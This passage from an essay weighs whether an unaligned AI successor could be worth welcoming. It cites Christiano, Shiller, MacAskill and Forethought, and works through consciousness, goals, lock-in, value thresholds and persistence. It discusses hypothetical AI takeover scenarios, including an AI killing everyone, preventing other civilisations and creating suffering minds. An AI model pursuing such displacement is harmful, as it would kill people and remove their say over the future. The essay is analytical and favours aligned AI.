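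Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. A conscious AI might deserve our sympathy and still do nothing worthwhile with the stars. He says we like to compare AIs to children but could just as well compare them to companies, and picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Companies will also be able to build AIs that are extremely good at seeming sympathetic.

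In his example of an AI that might pass, people would simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation, check whether its members would themselves treat others well, and let it out only if they would. He admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. He uses it to illustrate how a successor could be good without sharing our particular goals, because it came from a process much like the one that produced us.

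He guessed that such successors might recover 25% of the value lost through unaligned AI, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. Even if he had a good successor ready, he would rather build an aligned AI, since people could still decide to hand over to the successor later.

### Reasons not to welcome one

The most basic worry is that the AI might feel nothing. A million years of machines without experiences would contain no happiness. Shiller accepts that it is reasonable to think we could never know whether an artificial mind was conscious, but he warns opponents not to rely on this because we may come to understand consciousness better.

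*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives some reasons for optimism that such AIs would be conscious. Many people think that octopuses and humans are both conscious, yet our last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may not be very rare. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could imitate. But according to the post, the number of conscious AIs will probably depend mainly on whether they do the work more cheaply than unconscious ones. If they were even slightly more expensive, competition could remove them over thousands of redesigns.

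The AI might also have goals that nobody would endorse. The usual example is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. The post on unaligned AIs argues that training on human writing makes such a random goal unlikely, and that an AI might enjoy making paperclips as much as a person enjoys owning an expensive watch. A utilitarian who wants as much satisfaction as possible might not care whose preferences the future satisfied. Christiano would be more concerned. The argument about training is also weaker over a million years than over a decade, because an AI's first goals might resemble ours after it learned from us, but its 10,000th redesign would have learned mostly from other AIs.

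Finally, displacing people could wrong them whatever came afterwards. If an AI killed everybody and then created a splendid civilisation, most people would still call it murder. The post on unaligned AIs treats the deaths as the main harm, but not as far worse than the deaths from old age that the same people would otherwise face over several decades. This overlooks the difference between dying and being killed, as well as what people would lose besides their lives, such as their children's futures and any say in what happens next.

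Shiller's version avoids this objection because nobody has to take part, but a voluntary plan probably would not end in extinction. If only one person in a thousand wanted humanity to continue, that would still be eight million people, and their descendants might want the same. Extinction would then require somebody to stop them from having children, which Shiller rules out.

### A lasting AI compared with an empty planet

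A lasting AI with bad goals could be worse than no AI at all, because it would stop anyone else from doing better. Human extinction may therefore not be the worst possible outcome.

If people died out but most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that Earth stays habitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these guesses give about a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. An AI that controlled the Earth and nearby stars could prevent that replacement.

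Let a human future be worth 1, a lasting AI's future a, and a replacement civilisation's future r. Extinction without a lasting AI is then worth about 0.75r, so the AI improves on it only if

a > 0.75r.

If other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, the AI's future has to be at least 75% as good as a human one. If they would be only a fifth as good, it has to be at least 15% as good. These thresholds are only as reliable as MacAskill's guesses. For example, if aliens are so rare that the chance of their coming is 10%, the first threshold falls from 75% to 55%.

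The future the AI creates could also be worse than an empty planet, because it could contain minds that suffer. Animals evolved to feel pain because it guides behaviour, and an AI that built billions of worker minds might make them feel pain too if it found no simpler way to control them. An AI that did not care about suffering would have no reason to look for a painless alternative. If it were long-lived, it could keep making these minds for a million years.

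An AI that stopped working soon after its builders' civilisation ended would do less damage than one that lasted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an AI able to destroy the world's institutions would still need another way to kill every survivor. If 10,000 people were left and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 1,400 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 14,000. The survivors would have less oil and poorer ores than we had, but they would have a long time to rebuild.

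If no humans survived, another species might eventually build a civilisation, depending on the state in which the AI left the planet. Landry and Ellen fear that machines would make the Earth uninhabitable within 500 years. If an AI did this before it broke down, even an early breakdown would come too late to help another species.

An AI with good goals could also do more for the future the longer it lasted. Some of the experts in *Why They Disagree* expect AI to protect people from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers, and that protection would be much more valuable if the AI did not break down or change its goals.

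### What follows for choices made now

If an AI could last and keep its goals, choosing those goals too early could be a very serious mistake. Suppose people have to pick between two goals for it, and have a 60% chance of picking the better one today but would have a 90% chance after 1,000 years of thought. If the AI will last a million years in total, waiting uses up only 0.1% of the time and is clearly worthwhile. If it will last only 2,000 years, waiting uses up half the time, and a 90% chance of having the better goal for the remaining half is worse than a 60% chance of having it for the whole time.

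Waiting can also be dangerous. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that left people unable to make the decision, they would have only a 37% chance of still being able to make it after the 1,000 years, and would do better to choose at once. So the value of keeping a decision reversible depends on how safe the world is in the meantime.

People who want to keep the future open may need some lock-in to do it. Forethought thinks it could be good to have an institution that changes only through processes that people endorse, such as votes or moral reflection. It might, for instance, permanently prevent anyone from locking in bad values. But building it could require some of the techniques a dictator would use. MacAskill adds that the world might agree on only a few minimal moral rules and then find that these lead step by step to much more extensive ones.

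If an AI would stop soon after its builders, its goals matter less for the distant future, and its dependence on people matters more. A handover would remain reversible only as long as enough people still knew how to run the power stations and chip factories. If those people retired before the machines could manage alone, neither could recover. Anyone drawn to Shiller's plan would therefore want to see the AI's industry run without human help for a long time first. On this view, the survival of people and other living things also matters more than the AI's purpose, since only they would be left.

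If competition would change the AI into something else, careful work on its first goals might have little effect after a few thousand years. The arrangement that allows or prevents competition, such as having one coordinated system or many rivals, could last. Forethought gives an example of lock-in that has nothing to do with anyone's values, in which independent groups send colonists in different directions and can never be coordinated again. MacAskill thinks large-scale settlement of space could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate research, because sending small probes to other stars takes so little of the Sun's energy.
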